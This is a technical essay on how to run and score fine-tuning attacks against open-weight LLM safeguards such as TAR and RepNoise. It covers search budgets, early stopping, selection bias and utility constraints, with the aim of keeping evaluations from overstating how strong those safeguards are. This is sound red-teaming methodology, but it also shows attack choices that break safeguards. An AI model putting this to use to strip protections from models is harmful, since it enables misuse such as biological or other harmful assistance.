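Optuna's built-in methods ignore failed trials when they choose new configurations. If very high learning rates make the attack code crash, the search may therefore keep returning to those rates. Recording each of these crashes as a completed attack with a score of zero avoids this. If a run fails because of an unrelated machine fault, the tester should repeat it instead.

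Guided search also takes time, because later choices depend on earlier results. A tester with 40 GPUs could start 40 random runs at once and finish them all in the time of the longest. Starting 40 TPE runs at once would be random search, since there would be no results to learn from. Running eight at a time would give about five rounds, with at least the first being random. Guidance still requires finished runs in current versions of Optuna, but they make parallel searches less wasteful by discouraging simultaneous runs from using nearly identical settings.

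Guided runs don't give a reliable estimate of how much of the search space contains successful attacks, because they are not a random sample of it. If 25 of 40 random runs break a safeguard, the tester can estimate that roughly 60% of the space, weighted by how they sampled it, contains successful attacks. With the same result from guided runs, the true share could be 5%, because the software may have found one small region and stayed there. The usual formulas for how likely a search is to miss a successful region assume independent draws, so they apply only to the random runs. Testers should label which runs were random and which were guided in published results.

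A sensible order is to sample settings at random, use guided search around several of the best results, and then change one setting at a time from the strongest attack. The last step adds few runs and shows which settings the attack depends on.

### Stopping weak runs early

Testers can also try to save compute by stopping attacks that seem to be failing. Successive halving does this in rounds. A tester might start 32 attacks, keep the best 16 after 32 steps, the best eight after 64, four after 128, two after 256 and one after 512, and run that one to 1,024 steps. This takes 3,584 training steps, 89% fewer than the 32,768 needed to run all 32 attacks to the end.

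Successive halving works if attacks that will succeed already look better early on. TAR breaks this assumption because its loss plateaus for about 500 steps. Successive halving would make four of its five cuts during the plateau and the fifth just as it was ending.

Suppose four of the 32 attacks would break the safeguard by step 1,000, but early stopping chooses which attacks to cut no better than chance. The surviving attack would be one of the four 12.5% of the time. The same compute would be enough to run three randomly chosen attacks at full length, and at least one of those would succeed 34% of the time. Against this kind of safeguard, early stopping is worse than running fewer attacks at full length.

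Cutting attacks early may also favour the wrong schedules. After 32 steps, an attack with 100 warmup steps has accumulated only about a sixth of the total learning rate of a constant-rate attack, so it may look weak only because it has barely begun. Against TAR, the loss spike in the constant-rate attack could hide this disadvantage, but other safeguards may not produce one.

Hyperband reduces the risk by running several versions of successive halving that differ in how soon they make their first cut. One version might start cutting after 16 steps, another after 64 and a third after 256, while a fourth runs every attack to 1,024 steps. Each gets about the same compute. Only the fourth is sure to keep a successful attack that plateaus for 500 steps, so about three-quarters of the compute would go to versions that might drop it.

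una-auxme's *API Reference*, a guide to using Optuna from the programming language Julia, describes a simpler option, the median rule, which stops a run if its best result so far is worse than the median of previous runs at the same step. On a plateau, noise would cause this rule to stop about half of the attacks. The software can postpone the rule until a chosen step, but postponing it to step 600 of 1,024 would save at most about 20% of the compute if it then stopped half of the runs. The tester also has to know how long the plateau lasts, which could be longer for another safeguard than for TAR.

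It is safer to stop attacks that have already succeeded. Suppose a tester wants to know whether any attack can raise WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60%. If a run passes 60% at step 90 and the model still meets the utility constraint, the tester can stop there and use the remaining steps on another model. This saves the most compute when safeguards are weak, and attacks on strong safeguards still get the full number of steps.

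## How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends mostly on how rare successful attacks are. If one random configuration in three breaks a safeguard, eight runs have a more than 95% chance of including a success. If only one in fifty does, the tester needs 149 runs for the same chance. Testers don't know this proportion in advance, and published budgets range from three runs per model to several hundred.

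### Published budgets and their cost

| Test | Configurations per model | Runs per configuration | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR's revised biosecurity test | 26 | 3 | 78 |
| TamperBench, models up to 8 billion parameters | 40 for each of 8 attacks | 1 | 320 |
| TamperBench, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters | 30 for each of 1 or 2 attacks | 1 | 30 or 60 |
| Rosati and colleagues' learning-rate test (2026) | 5 | 3 | 15 |
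| Zloczower and colleagues' long attacks | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Tamirisa and colleagues also ran 24 attacks on TAR in chemical security and 24 in cybersecurity, with three seeds per attack, bringing its total to 222 runs across the three subjects. They ran the same attacks on four other methods, for 1,110 runs in all.

TamperBench's main comparison took 21 models × 8 attacks × 40 runs, or 6,720 runs. Hossain and colleagues used the same protocol on 21 models to which they had added defenses, which roughly doubles the total. Each attacked model also has to answer 560 MMLU-Pro questions and prompts from StrongREJECT, which has 313. If every run uses the full StrongREJECT set, the 6,720 runs produce almost six million answers to grade. For an attack of only 16 steps, the scoring may well take longer than the training.

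The number of runs is a poor guide to the amount of training. TAR's 78 biosecurity runs lasted 500 steps each, for 39,000 steps in total, mostly at a batch size of 64. A TamperBench search that picked its six attack lengths equally often would average 333 steps per run, or about 13,300 steps over 40 runs, at a batch size of 16 on one GPU. TAR's test processed about 12 times as many examples as one such search but tried fewer configurations. A tester with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between running longer attacks and running more of them.

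### The chance of finding a rare attack

Let p be the share of the search space in which attacks succeed, weighted by how the tester samples it. One random run misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of the space that works | Chance of a success in 40 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
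|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.99% | 14 |
| 10% | 98.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 87% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 33% | 299 |

For small values of p, the last column is close to 3/p. Halving the share that works doubles the number of runs.

A few ordinary requirements can reduce the share of successful settings to about 5%. For example, a safeguard might fail only if the learning rate is in a particular tenfold band of TamperBench's range (one-third of the draws), the attack uses one of the two longest lengths (one-third) and the schedule is cosine decay (half). The successful share is then 1/18, or 5.6%, and 40 random runs have a 90% chance of including at least one success. If the attack also needs one particular prompt format out of three, the share drops to 1/54 and the chance falls to 53%.

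These odds apply to each model separately. In a benchmark of 21 models where 5% of the search space produces a successful attack on each, a single 40-run random search per model would miss that region on two or three of them. Those models' safeguards would appear to have survived, although they were no stronger than the others'.

### What a failed search rules out

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the successful share of the search space when every run fails. If that share is p, the chance that 40 random runs all miss it is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 7.2%, so after 40 failures the successful share could still be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence. The limit is 9.5% after 30 failures and 3.0% after 100.

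If 7.2% of the settings in the search space produce a successful attack, an attacker who samples them the same way as the tester will need about 14 runs on average. Forty failed runs therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that an attacker could break the safeguard with, on average, about a third of the tester's runs.

The calculation also requires independent random draws, so it doesn't work for guided runs. If the first ten runs of a 40-run guided search are random, only those ten count, and if all ten fail, p could still be as high as 26%. The other 30 may well have made a success more likely, but the formula doesn't account for that. It doesn't apply to TAR's list of 26 attacks either, because the researchers chose those attacks deliberately.

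More runs won't test configurations outside the search space, such as the 100-step warmup missing from TAR's test. The choice of ranges also changes p. Widening the learning-rate range from three tenfold bands to five, without adding any rates that work, cuts the successful share by two-fifths, so the safeguard looks harder to break in the same number of runs. A limit on p therefore means little unless the tester publishes the search space with it.

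### How the best score grows with the budget

The formula above treats each run as a success or a failure. Many attacks succeed partly, and a tester may want to know what score to expect from a search of a given size. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, introduced a way to estimate this for ordinary machine learning from the random runs a researcher has already made. The expected best score of n runs is

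E(n) = Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)^n − P(score < v)^n],

where the sum covers every score v that occurred. The first term in the brackets is the chance that all n runs score v or less, and the second is the chance that they all score less than v. The difference is the chance that the best run scores exactly v.

In an example with ten attacks on a safeguard, measured by accuracy on hazardous questions, eight leave accuracy at 25%, one raises it to 45% and one to 65%. The estimate treats these ten scores as the whole population and draws from them with replacement, so the same run can come up twice.

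| Runs in the search | Best is 25% | Best is 45% | Best is 65% | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 5 | 33% | 26% | 41% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 24% | 65% | 55.9% |

A tester who made one run would typically report that the safeguard holds, while one who made ten would most likely report that it fails badly. Publishing the whole curve of attack results against number of runs lets readers see both results and look up the number of runs that concerns them.

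The expected best after ten draws is below the 65% that the tester observed, because ten draws with replacement miss the strongest run about a third of the time. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this method underestimates the true value on average, and derived an unbiased version that draws without replacement. In the example, the unbiased version gives 31% for one run, 50.6% for five and 65% for ten. The bias makes a method look a little worse than it is when researchers compare ordinary models, but in a tampering test it makes the attack look weaker and the safeguard look stronger than they are.

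The unbiased version also has a weakness: its last point is the best score observed, which one lucky run can set. The average can also mislead when scores are this far apart. In the example, the average for five runs is 46.6%, but no five-run search ends at that score. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) recommends the median instead, which half of all searches reach or exceed. Here the median is 25% for up to three runs, 45% for four to six, and 65% for seven or more.

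### How uncertain the curve is

Both versions can be badly wrong with few runs. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers twice, each time with a different sample of 25 random runs per classifier. The more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 runs in one comparison, depending on the estimation method, but never did in the other. A reader could not have predicted this disagreement from the curves alone.

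Researchers often measure such uncertainty with the bootstrap, resampling the observed runs many times and checking how much the estimate varies. Resampling can't produce a score higher than the best one observed, so the bootstrap works poorly for a maximum. In simulations with 50 runs, Tang and colleagues used it to compute 95% intervals for the expected best score in a search of 20 runs. The intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

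Lourie and colleagues then developed the first valid confidence bands for these curves. To put a useful upper limit on the best of k runs at 80% confidence, a tester needs about 6.25 × k runs. Forty random attacks are therefore enough to put an upper limit on what an attacker might typically achieve with six attempts, while doing the same for 40 attempts takes 250. A safety claim depends on this upper limit, which is the part of the band that needs the most runs because the sample may miss a rare strong attack.

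A newer method needs fewer runs but makes stronger assumptions. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, made 1,024 random runs on each of three ordinary training tasks. They found that near the best settings, the score drops roughly in proportion to the square of the distance from them, plus some random noise. If d is the number of settings that effectively matter, the share of configurations scoring within g of the best possible score is proportional to g^(d/2), ignoring the noise. Halving the gap to the best score therefore takes about twice as many runs if two settings matter, four times as many if four do, and eight times as many if six do.

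The researchers fitted this shape to 48 runs and could extrapolate beyond them, whereas the earlier bands became uninformative after eight. Nobody appears to have tested the method on tampering attacks. In the three ordinary tasks, between 34% and 57% of random configurations were good enough for the simple shape to apply. If 40 attacks all leave a model's accuracy at chance, there are no good runs to fit. The method could help a tester estimate how much stronger a partly successful attack might get, but it offers little help in deciding whether any attack would work.

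*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* provides the one direct measurement of search budgets on open-weight safeguards. It compares a full search of 96 configurations with smaller random samples, and reports that 20 configurations, about a fifth of the search, reached on average 60% of the full search's success rate. The six results in its table average higher, at about 67%, and range from 51% to 86%. A tester who stopped at 20 would have found that the safeguards could fail but underestimated the attack's success rate.

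Those figures count a harmful request as answered if any configuration worked on it, so adding a configuration can raise the score but never lower it. If a search keeps only the single best run, its curve could level off earlier or later than this one.

### When to stop searching

A tester could keep going until the best score stops rising. This adapts the search to the safeguard, since a weak one fails early and the tester can move on. But the best score can also stay flat because the search hasn't yet found the hyperparameters that break the safeguard. If those make up 5% of the search space, the first 20 random runs will all miss them 36% of the time, and a tester who stops after 20 runs without improvement would wrongly pass the safeguard.

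An expected-best curve doesn't help spot this, because it flattens by construction. Dodge and colleagues note that it approaches the best observed score as the number of draws grows, and they make no claim about results beyond the runs made. In the ten-run example, the curve would level off at 65% even if the next real run scored 70%. A second, independent search that ends at about the same score would be better evidence.

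Alternatively, testers can describe an attacker and search as much as that attacker could. This gives them a number to defend and gives readers a claim they can check. But testers must state what the limit covers, and Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as an example without making clear whether this applies to one run or the whole search. If it applies to one run, the attacker can still make any number of runs. If it applies to the whole search, the attacker gets only one full-length run, and the researchers' own test, with 39,000 steps, far exceeded the limit in their threat model.

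A spending limit is clearer because it covers both the search and the final attack. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* each ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Wallace and colleagues' adversary, who has a seven-figure budget, could pay for around 10,000 such attacks on a model of that size. None of the published budgets above comes close to that. For a model with a hundred billion parameters or more, each run costs much more, so the attacker can afford fewer runs and the gap between tester and attacker narrows.

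Matching the attacker's budget is the better basis for a claim when that budget is modest, because the tester can afford to do it. If the attacker's budget is large, the tester will usually run out of money first, and then has to say that the test covers only smaller budgets. Checking whether the score is still rising is useful in both cases. If the last ten runs of a 40-run search set two new best scores, an attacker with 80 runs would probably do better.

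### Who pays for the search

Both approaches are for an attacker who searches alone. One person could instead find a working configuration and publish it, and everyone else would then need only one run. If the search takes 149 runs and 100 people use the result, the average is about 2.5 runs per person. Someone could also publish the altered model itself, and then the others would need no runs.

Researchers often describe the aim of tamper resistance as making attacks require more resources. This was already the stated purpose of self-destructing models, a 2023 method that Tamirisa and colleagues adapted for comparison with TAR. They acknowledge that tamper resistance increases the resources an adversary initially needs, but that someone can eventually get around it, after which the released model stays vulnerable.

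The need for a search still makes attacks somewhat harder. The first attacker needs time and skill to find good settings, and the delay may matter if defences against the misuse are improving meanwhile. Someone planning serious harm may also be working in secret and unable to ask for help. Good settings don't always carry over from one model to another, so a new release could require a new search.

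But these are reasons to count the search only once, and a developer who counts it for every attacker will overstate the protection. A new search may also be short, since a single learning rate was enough to break all nine defended Llamas. Even partial knowledge of what works can greatly reduce the searching an attacker has to do. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, ten configurations selected for their results on a separate set of requests reached 85% of the full search's success rate, well above the rate for 20 random ones.

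Evaluations should report the compute used by the search separately from the compute used by the best attack. If a safeguard takes 300 runs to break but the winning attack needs only 50 steps, it protects against the first attacker and hardly anyone after that, because later attackers can reuse the winning settings. If an attack is easy to find but takes 50,000 steps, everyone who starts from the original model has to run those steps, at least until somebody shares the modified model.

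### New configurations or new seeds

With a fixed number of runs, a tester can try many configurations once each or fewer configurations several times. Dodge and colleagues note that the seed can be treated as another setting, and in a random search each run can draw a new one. The share p then accounts for luck, because a configuration that works with half of all seeds counts half as much as one that always works.

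Trying new configurations is a better way to find a first success than repeating the same ones with new seeds. Suppose 10% of configurations can break a safeguard, each with half of all seeds, and the other 90% never do. A run with a random configuration and seed then has a 5% chance of success. The table shows three ways to divide 60 runs between configurations and seeds.

| Configurations | Seeds for each | Chance of at least one success |
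|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 3 | 84% |
| 12 | 5 | 71% |

A failed run makes it more likely that the configuration can't succeed. After one failure, a configuration has only a 2.6% chance of succeeding with a second seed, compared with 5% for a new configuration. With random sampling, using a new configuration for every run is at least as likely to find a success as repeating configurations with different seeds, whatever the mix of good and bad configurations. By this reasoning, TAR's biosecurity test would have been more likely to find a strong attack if its 78 runs had used 78 different configurations instead of 26 with three seeds each.

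Once a configuration has succeeded or come close, repeating it with new seeds becomes more valuable. In the same example, a configuration that has worked once will work again with half of all new seeds, a higher success rate than new random configurations would have. Repeats also show whether the attack is reliable. A sensible split of 60 runs might use 50 to try different configurations and the last ten to test the best two with five new seeds each.

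Ordinary training is a poor guide to how much the random seed matters in these attacks. Lourie and colleagues took eight configurations of an image classifier from across the range of results and retrained each 128 times. Among the better configurations, the error rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only about 0.12 percentage points. But the same attack on TAR could fail with one seed and recover most of the lost knowledge with another.

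Their experiment may still help to interpret that variation. The worst configurations had the largest differences between seeds, and the differences shrank to a small, constant size as the settings improved. The attacks on TAR fit this pattern, since the attack with the longer warmup was stronger and varied less between seeds. So if an attack's results vary widely between seeds, slightly different settings may work better, and the tester could use the next few runs to try some before running more seeds.

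### Equal budgets for defended and undefended models

To measure how much a safeguard helps, a tester attacks the model with and without it. The difference in attack success can depend heavily on the number of runs. In the next table, attacks succeed with half of the hyperparameter settings in the search space on the undefended model and with 5% of them on the defended one.

| Random runs on each model | Success against the undefended model | Success against the defended model |
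|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The safeguard makes each attack run ten times less likely to succeed, so it looks excellent after five runs and nearly useless after 60. Both results are correct, because the safeguard stops people who try a few times but barely affects those who search thoroughly.

Dodge and colleagues found the same dependence in ordinary machine learning. They ran each of two text classifiers, a simple one and a neural network, 50 times with random hyperparameters. The simple classifier had the higher expected score in searches of fewer than ten runs, but the neural network had the higher one in larger searches. Researchers who each tested only one budget could therefore have disagreed about which classifier was better.

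If a developer tunes the attack on the undefended model over 40 runs but makes only five runs on the defended version, the undefended model may look easier to break only because the attack had more attempts. TamperBench avoids this in its main comparison by giving every model 40 runs per attack, but its larger models had only 30. If runs are random and 5% of the search space produces a successful attack, that lowers the chance of finding one from 87% to 79%. The smaller budget could have made the large models look safer, so it doesn't weaken the finding that they were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

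A tester can make different numbers of runs on the two models, as long as the models are compared at the same budget. Attacks on an undefended model usually succeed quickly, so the last 30 of 40 may add little information. The tester could make 20 random runs on the undefended model and 60 on the defended one, compare the two expected-best curves for searches of up to 20 runs, and use the remaining 40 runs on the defended model to learn more about the worst case. As a rough guide to whether two curves really differ, Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest calling the evidence strong if the confidence bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other model's estimate.

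The search space should be the same for both models, because narrower ranges around good settings make any model easier to tune. It also has to be wide enough for both, since a safeguard can change which learning rates work. If the runs take different amounts of compute, as when one search mostly uses 1,024-step attacks and the other 64-step ones, the comparison should use total compute. Dodge and colleagues calculate this by multiplying the number of runs by the average training time. Ten runs of 1,024 steps on a defended model involve as many training steps as 160 runs of 64 steps on an undefended one, so a chart that counts only runs would understate the defended model's compute relative to the undefended model's by a factor of about 16.

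## How should the best run be chosen and scored?

A tester should pick the strongest run using one set of questions, then score it on a separate set. If the tester uses the same answers for both, the published score will tend to be too high, because the top-scoring run in a search is usually lucky as well as strong. The tester also needs a utility constraint, a rule that discards attacks which damage the model's general ability too much. How strict this rule should be depends on what the attacker wants to use the model for.

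### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose 40 attacks all produce models with a true StrongREJECT score of 0.80, meaning the average each would get over an unlimited number of harmful requests. Each measured score differs from 0.80 by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean of the 40 scores will be very close to 0.80, but the highest will be about 0.843 on average, because the expected maximum of 40 draws from a normal distribution is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean (0.80 + 2.16 × 0.02 = 0.843).

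| Runs with a true score of 0.80 | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 0.831 |
| 40 | 0.843 |
| 320 | 0.858 |

The last row is there because a worst-case score in TamperBench is the highest result across eight searches of 40 runs each and one embedding attack.

Noise of 0.02 is realistic. If an attacked model refuses 10% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests and scores 0.93 on each of the others, the standard error of its average is already 0.016. Randomness in the model's answers and inconsistent grading add to that. Some of this error doesn't affect which run is chosen, because all 40 models answer the same requests. If those requests happen to be easy to comply with, every score rises and the same run still scores highest. The excess in the table comes from the noise that differs between runs.

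The excess is largest when many runs are about equally good. If one attack truly scores 0.80 and the other 39 score 0.50, the strong attack will win and its measured score will average 0.80, so there is no bias. Guided search tends to produce near-ties, since it keeps trying settings close to its best results. The expected-best curves in the previous section have the same weakness, because they treat every measured score as exact.

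Noise can also make the tester pick the wrong run. Suppose one attack has a true score of 0.84 and ten others have 0.80. With noise of 0.02, one of the ten will score highest about a third of the time.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is the classic account of both problems. Cawley and Talbot tuned a small classifier on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each, minimising the cross-validation error. To calculate this error, they split the examples into four parts, trained on three, measured the error on the fourth, and averaged over the four possible choices. Because they had generated the data, they could also estimate each classifier's true error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the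 search began to fit quirks of the 64 examples.

Cawley and Talbot found that the effect was often as large as the difference between competing algorithms. It is probably smaller in a tampering test, because a search of 40 runs scored on several hundred requests is less likely to pick a run that scored well by chance. But differences between safeguards can be small too. Four safeguards in TamperBench ended within 0.04 of the undefended model.

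### Lucky scores and lucky attacks

The tester can remove luck in the measurement by scoring the same model again on new questions, but luck in the attack remains because the attacker can keep the weights from a lucky seed.

The tester should therefore score the best run's weights on new questions, to estimate how capable the attacker's model is, and repeat the attack with new seeds, to see how often someone who copied the settings would succeed. If the best run scores 0.86 in the search, 0.83 on new questions, and between 0.30 and 0.45 in five repeats, the safeguard has still failed, because the attack produced a model that scores 0.83, even though the repeats show that the settings are unreliable.

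### Separate questions for choosing and reporting

The selection metric is the score that picks the best run, and the reporting metric is the score that the tester publishes for it. The two can use the same grader as long as they use different questions. A full procedure looks like this:

1. Before any attack, divide the questions into a validation set and a test set, and remove any that also appear in the attack data.
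2. Train each attack on the attack data alone.
3. Score every run, and every saved checkpoint within it, on the validation questions for both harmfulness and general ability.
4. Discard the checkpoints that break the utility constraint and pick the most harmful of the rest.
5. Score that checkpoint once on the test questions and publish the result.
6. Repeat the winning configuration with about five new seeds, again choosing checkpoints on the validation questions and reporting on the test questions.

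If the test score is well below the validation score, the tester should publish both, and not try the next-best runs on the test questions until one scores higher. After a few such attempts, the test set has become a second validation set.

Splitting the questions makes both scores noisier. With about half of StrongREJECT's requests in each set, the standard error in the example above rises from 0.016 to about 0.022. A tester can recover some of this precision by picking a winner on the first half and scoring it on the second, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. The two rounds may produce different winners, so the average measures the search procedure rather than one model. Cawley and Talbot recommend nested cross-validation, a fuller version of this method, and argue that researchers should compare combinations of algorithm and selection procedure instead of algorithms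 alone.

Swapping takes no extra attack runs if the tester has saved a score for every answer. The TamperBench toolkit caches each attacked model's answers, so anyone with those files could split the requests afterwards and calculate how much selection inflated each result.

A separate validation set helps avoid overstating an attack's strength, but it can also mislead. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* acknowledges that its full search, which counts a request as a success if any of 96 configurations works on it, may overstate the strength of a single attack. For one model defended with SEAM, the full search succeeded on 73% of requests from one benchmark, while the single configuration that did best in validation succeeded on 58%. On another benchmark, the single best configuration succeeded on only 8%, although the top five together reached 90%. Testing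 only that configuration would have badly underestimated the attack, so it is safer to evaluate the top few runs on the test questions and publish all of their results.

Taking the best answer to each request from any run, as the full search does, inflates the score more than picking one run for all requests. If each of 40 attacked models independently answers any given request 5% of the time, about 87% of requests will get an answer from at least one model. This is a fair measure of an attacker who keeps all 40 models and can recognise a good answer, but a poor one of someone who downloads a single altered model.

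### Test questions that also appear in the attack data

Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test items for RepNoise also appeared in the data its developers had used to train and attack the safeguard. Training the safeguard on test questions may make it resist them better than new ones, while training the attack on them can make the attack look stronger by teaching the model to repeat the answers.

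Overlap also changes which run scores best. In the following invented example, the first attack mostly memorises its training examples and the second teaches the model to comply in general.

| Attack | Harmfulness on questions from the attack data | Harmfulness on new questions | Score on a test with 75.3% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Generalises | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

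The test selects the first attack, even though the second would be far more useful to an attacker with their own questions. A large search makes this worse because it usually includes some runs with high learning rates or many passes through the data, and those are the most likely to memorise.

RepNoise still gave no significant protection when Qi and colleagues separated the attack data from the test questions, so overlap between the two does not explain why it looked weak in their other tests.

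RepNoise's developers took their training and test data from the separate training and test files of a published data set, but this official split did not prevent overlap, because the data set repeats many questions with different answers. A tester should therefore split such data by question, not by row, and search for duplicates even when the publisher provides a split.

### Choosing a checkpoint

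An attack can produce its most dangerous model before the final step. Suppose a model scores 0.78 on StrongREJECT and 43% on MMLU-Pro after 128 steps, and 0.84 and 38% after 512 steps. If the utility constraint requires at least 40.5% on MMLU-Pro, a tester who scores only the final model will discard the whole run, even though an attacker would have stopped at step 128.

The tester should use validation questions to choose the stopping point, because the loss on the attack data can keep falling while the model memorises its examples. Each checkpoint should then count as another candidate. Saving six checkpoints from each of 40 runs gives 240 scores instead of 40. If every checkpoint had a true score of 0.80 and the measurement errors were independent, the expected highest score would rise from 0.843 to 0.856. The real increase is smaller because checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar,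 but saving more of them still makes it more important to score the chosen one on separate test questions.

*TamperTest* (2026), a framework for comparing tamper resistance, measures safety and general ability throughout an attack instead of only before and after it. It multiplies the two scores at each check and takes the area under the resulting curve. This shows differences in how quickly attacks degrade models, which a single final score would miss. But the area in effect averages over the whole attack, and an attacker can stop at the best moment. The product also falls when an attack ruins the model's general ability, although such a model is of little use to anyone. For a worst-case claim, the score of the strongest checkpoint that meets the utility constraint is a better measure.

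### TamperBench's rule and the noise in its filter

Hossain and colleagues limit the loss in MMLU-Pro accuracy to 10% of the unattacked model's score, so a model that starts at 45% may lose up to 4.5 percentage points.

Their paper does not mention using separate questions to choose the best run and to score it, or rerunning the winner with new seeds. A code example on their introductory page for the toolkit measures ability on what appears from its name to be a validation part of MMLU-Pro, but the StrongREJECT test has no such label. The published harmfulness scores are therefore probably the same ones used to pick the winners. This can't explain the benchmark's main finding, because every model's worst-case score was above 0.74, and noise of 0.02 would add only about 0.06 even if all 320 fine-tuning runs on a model had the same true score.

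The filter is also noisy. At 45% accuracy on the benchmark's 560 MMLU-Pro questions, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/560), or 2.1 percentage points, which is nearly half the allowed drop.

| Model before the attack | MMLU-Pro score | Allowed drop in points | Allowed drop in questions | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 5.9 | 33 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 45% | 4.5 | 25 | 2.1 |
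| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 18% | 1.8 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3 models with CTRL or T-Vaccine | About 8% | 0.8 | 4 or 5 | 1.1 |

Suppose an attack truly lowers the undefended Llama's MMLU-Pro score by 7 points. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the measured drop will fall within the limit about 12% of the time. If a search contains ten such runs, the chance that at least one appears to stay within the limit is 71%. That run may then be chosen as the best, because attacks that lower MMLU-Pro more also tend to score higher on harmfulness. Across 48 pairs of models and attacks, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the change in MMLU-Pro and the change in StrongREJECT.

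The filter's true error could be somewhat larger or smaller, because the rule compares two measured scores. If the errors in those scores were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 3.0 points. But both models answer the same questions, which cancels part of the error. If the attack changes whether the model is right on 20% of the questions, the standard error is about 1.9 points.

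The filter is least reliable for models whose safeguards have already reduced their ability. TAR's allowance is only ten questions, about the same as its standard error. CTRL and T-Vaccine leave the Llama models with hardly any ability for the filter to measure. Formatting failures also hide about 6 points of TAR's ability, so an attack that happened to teach the model to answer with a letter could raise its score while damaging its knowledge.

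A tester can reduce these errors by using a longer test for only the few most harmful runs near the limit. Four times as many questions halve the standard error. Publishing the ability score beside the percentage drop also helps, because a TAR model that falls from 18% to 17% passes the relative limit, but an attacker who wants a capable assistant would probably choose a different model.

### Does every attacker need general ability?

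Without a utility constraint, the highest harmfulness score can come from a badly damaged model, such as the Qwen3-8B model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro after full fine-tuning. A damaged model can still score high on StrongREJECT by writing detailed, confident instructions that are wrong.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may not always need to preserve general ability. They describe the limit partly as a practical guard against over-fitting to the harmfulness metric. A search that tries many configurations may find one that exploits a weakness in the grader, and testing on new questions won't reveal this if the same grader scores the answers. Using a second grader or reading the answers can catch some of these cases. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of eight models before and after a LoRA attack. One of the 80 answers after the attack was incoherent,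 compared with 12 of the 80 before it.

How much ability the tampered model must retain depends on the misuse. An attacker who wants abusive messages needs fluent text but little of the physics or law that MMLU-Pro tests, while one who wants help with a long technical project needs a much more capable model. But even the second attacker could use a tampered model for the requests that an ordinary model refuses and an undamaged model for everything else. A strict limit on lost ability would then discard attacks that are still of some use to an attacker.

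MMLU-Pro may also measure the wrong abilities. Hossain and colleagues looked at 28 cases in which MMLU-Pro scores had dropped by at least 10%. In 79–89% of these cases, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding had also dropped by at least 10%. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no relation to the MMLU-Pro drop, though small models may do too badly on LAB-Bench for a change to show. Still, a tester concerned about biological misuse should not assume that a model which fails the MMLU-Pro limit has lost its biology skills. A better constraint would test the abilities that the misuse requires.

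A separate constraint is less necessary for tests of hazardous knowledge, because a model has to choose the right answers to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio and can't get there by writing convincing nonsense. A model that reaches that score could still be too damaged to explain or apply its answers, so the tester should also check its written responses.

The damage limit can change the results noticeably. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A tester who reported only the stricter limit would overstate these two models' resistance to an attacker who can accept the extra damage. Removing the limit would be the opposite error, because the tester would then count models too damaged for anyone to use.

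No single threshold suits every attacker, so a tester should choose one for the headline result before the search starts and report results at a few others beside it. Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores would be another form of selection. A chart that plots harmfulness against general ability, with one point per run, lets readers apply their own threshold. Hossain and colleagues published charts like this for three of their 70-run searches.

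### When an overstated attack does harm

For a decision about a single safeguard, it is usually better to overstate the attack's success than to understate it. A developer will nearly always make the same decision whether the tester reports the true value of 0.80 or an inflated 0.84. Some evaluators also want a high estimate. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the success of tampering attacks gives a conservative estimate of how well prompt-only attacks would succeed. An evaluator who uses tampering tests this way may not mind a slight overestimate.

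A held-out score is a fair estimate for the run the tester picked but, if anything, too low as an estimate of the worst case. Another run in the search may be stronger, and the search may have missed stronger attacks entirely. One could argue that this error roughly cancels the selection bias and that the tester should therefore keep the inflated score.

Leaving the inflation in the best run's score to offset untried attacks would be a mistake, because there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size. The inflation depends on the number of runs, the number of questions and how many runs are nearly tied, not on how good the untried attacks are. A tester who wants a safety margin should add one openly and explain its size.

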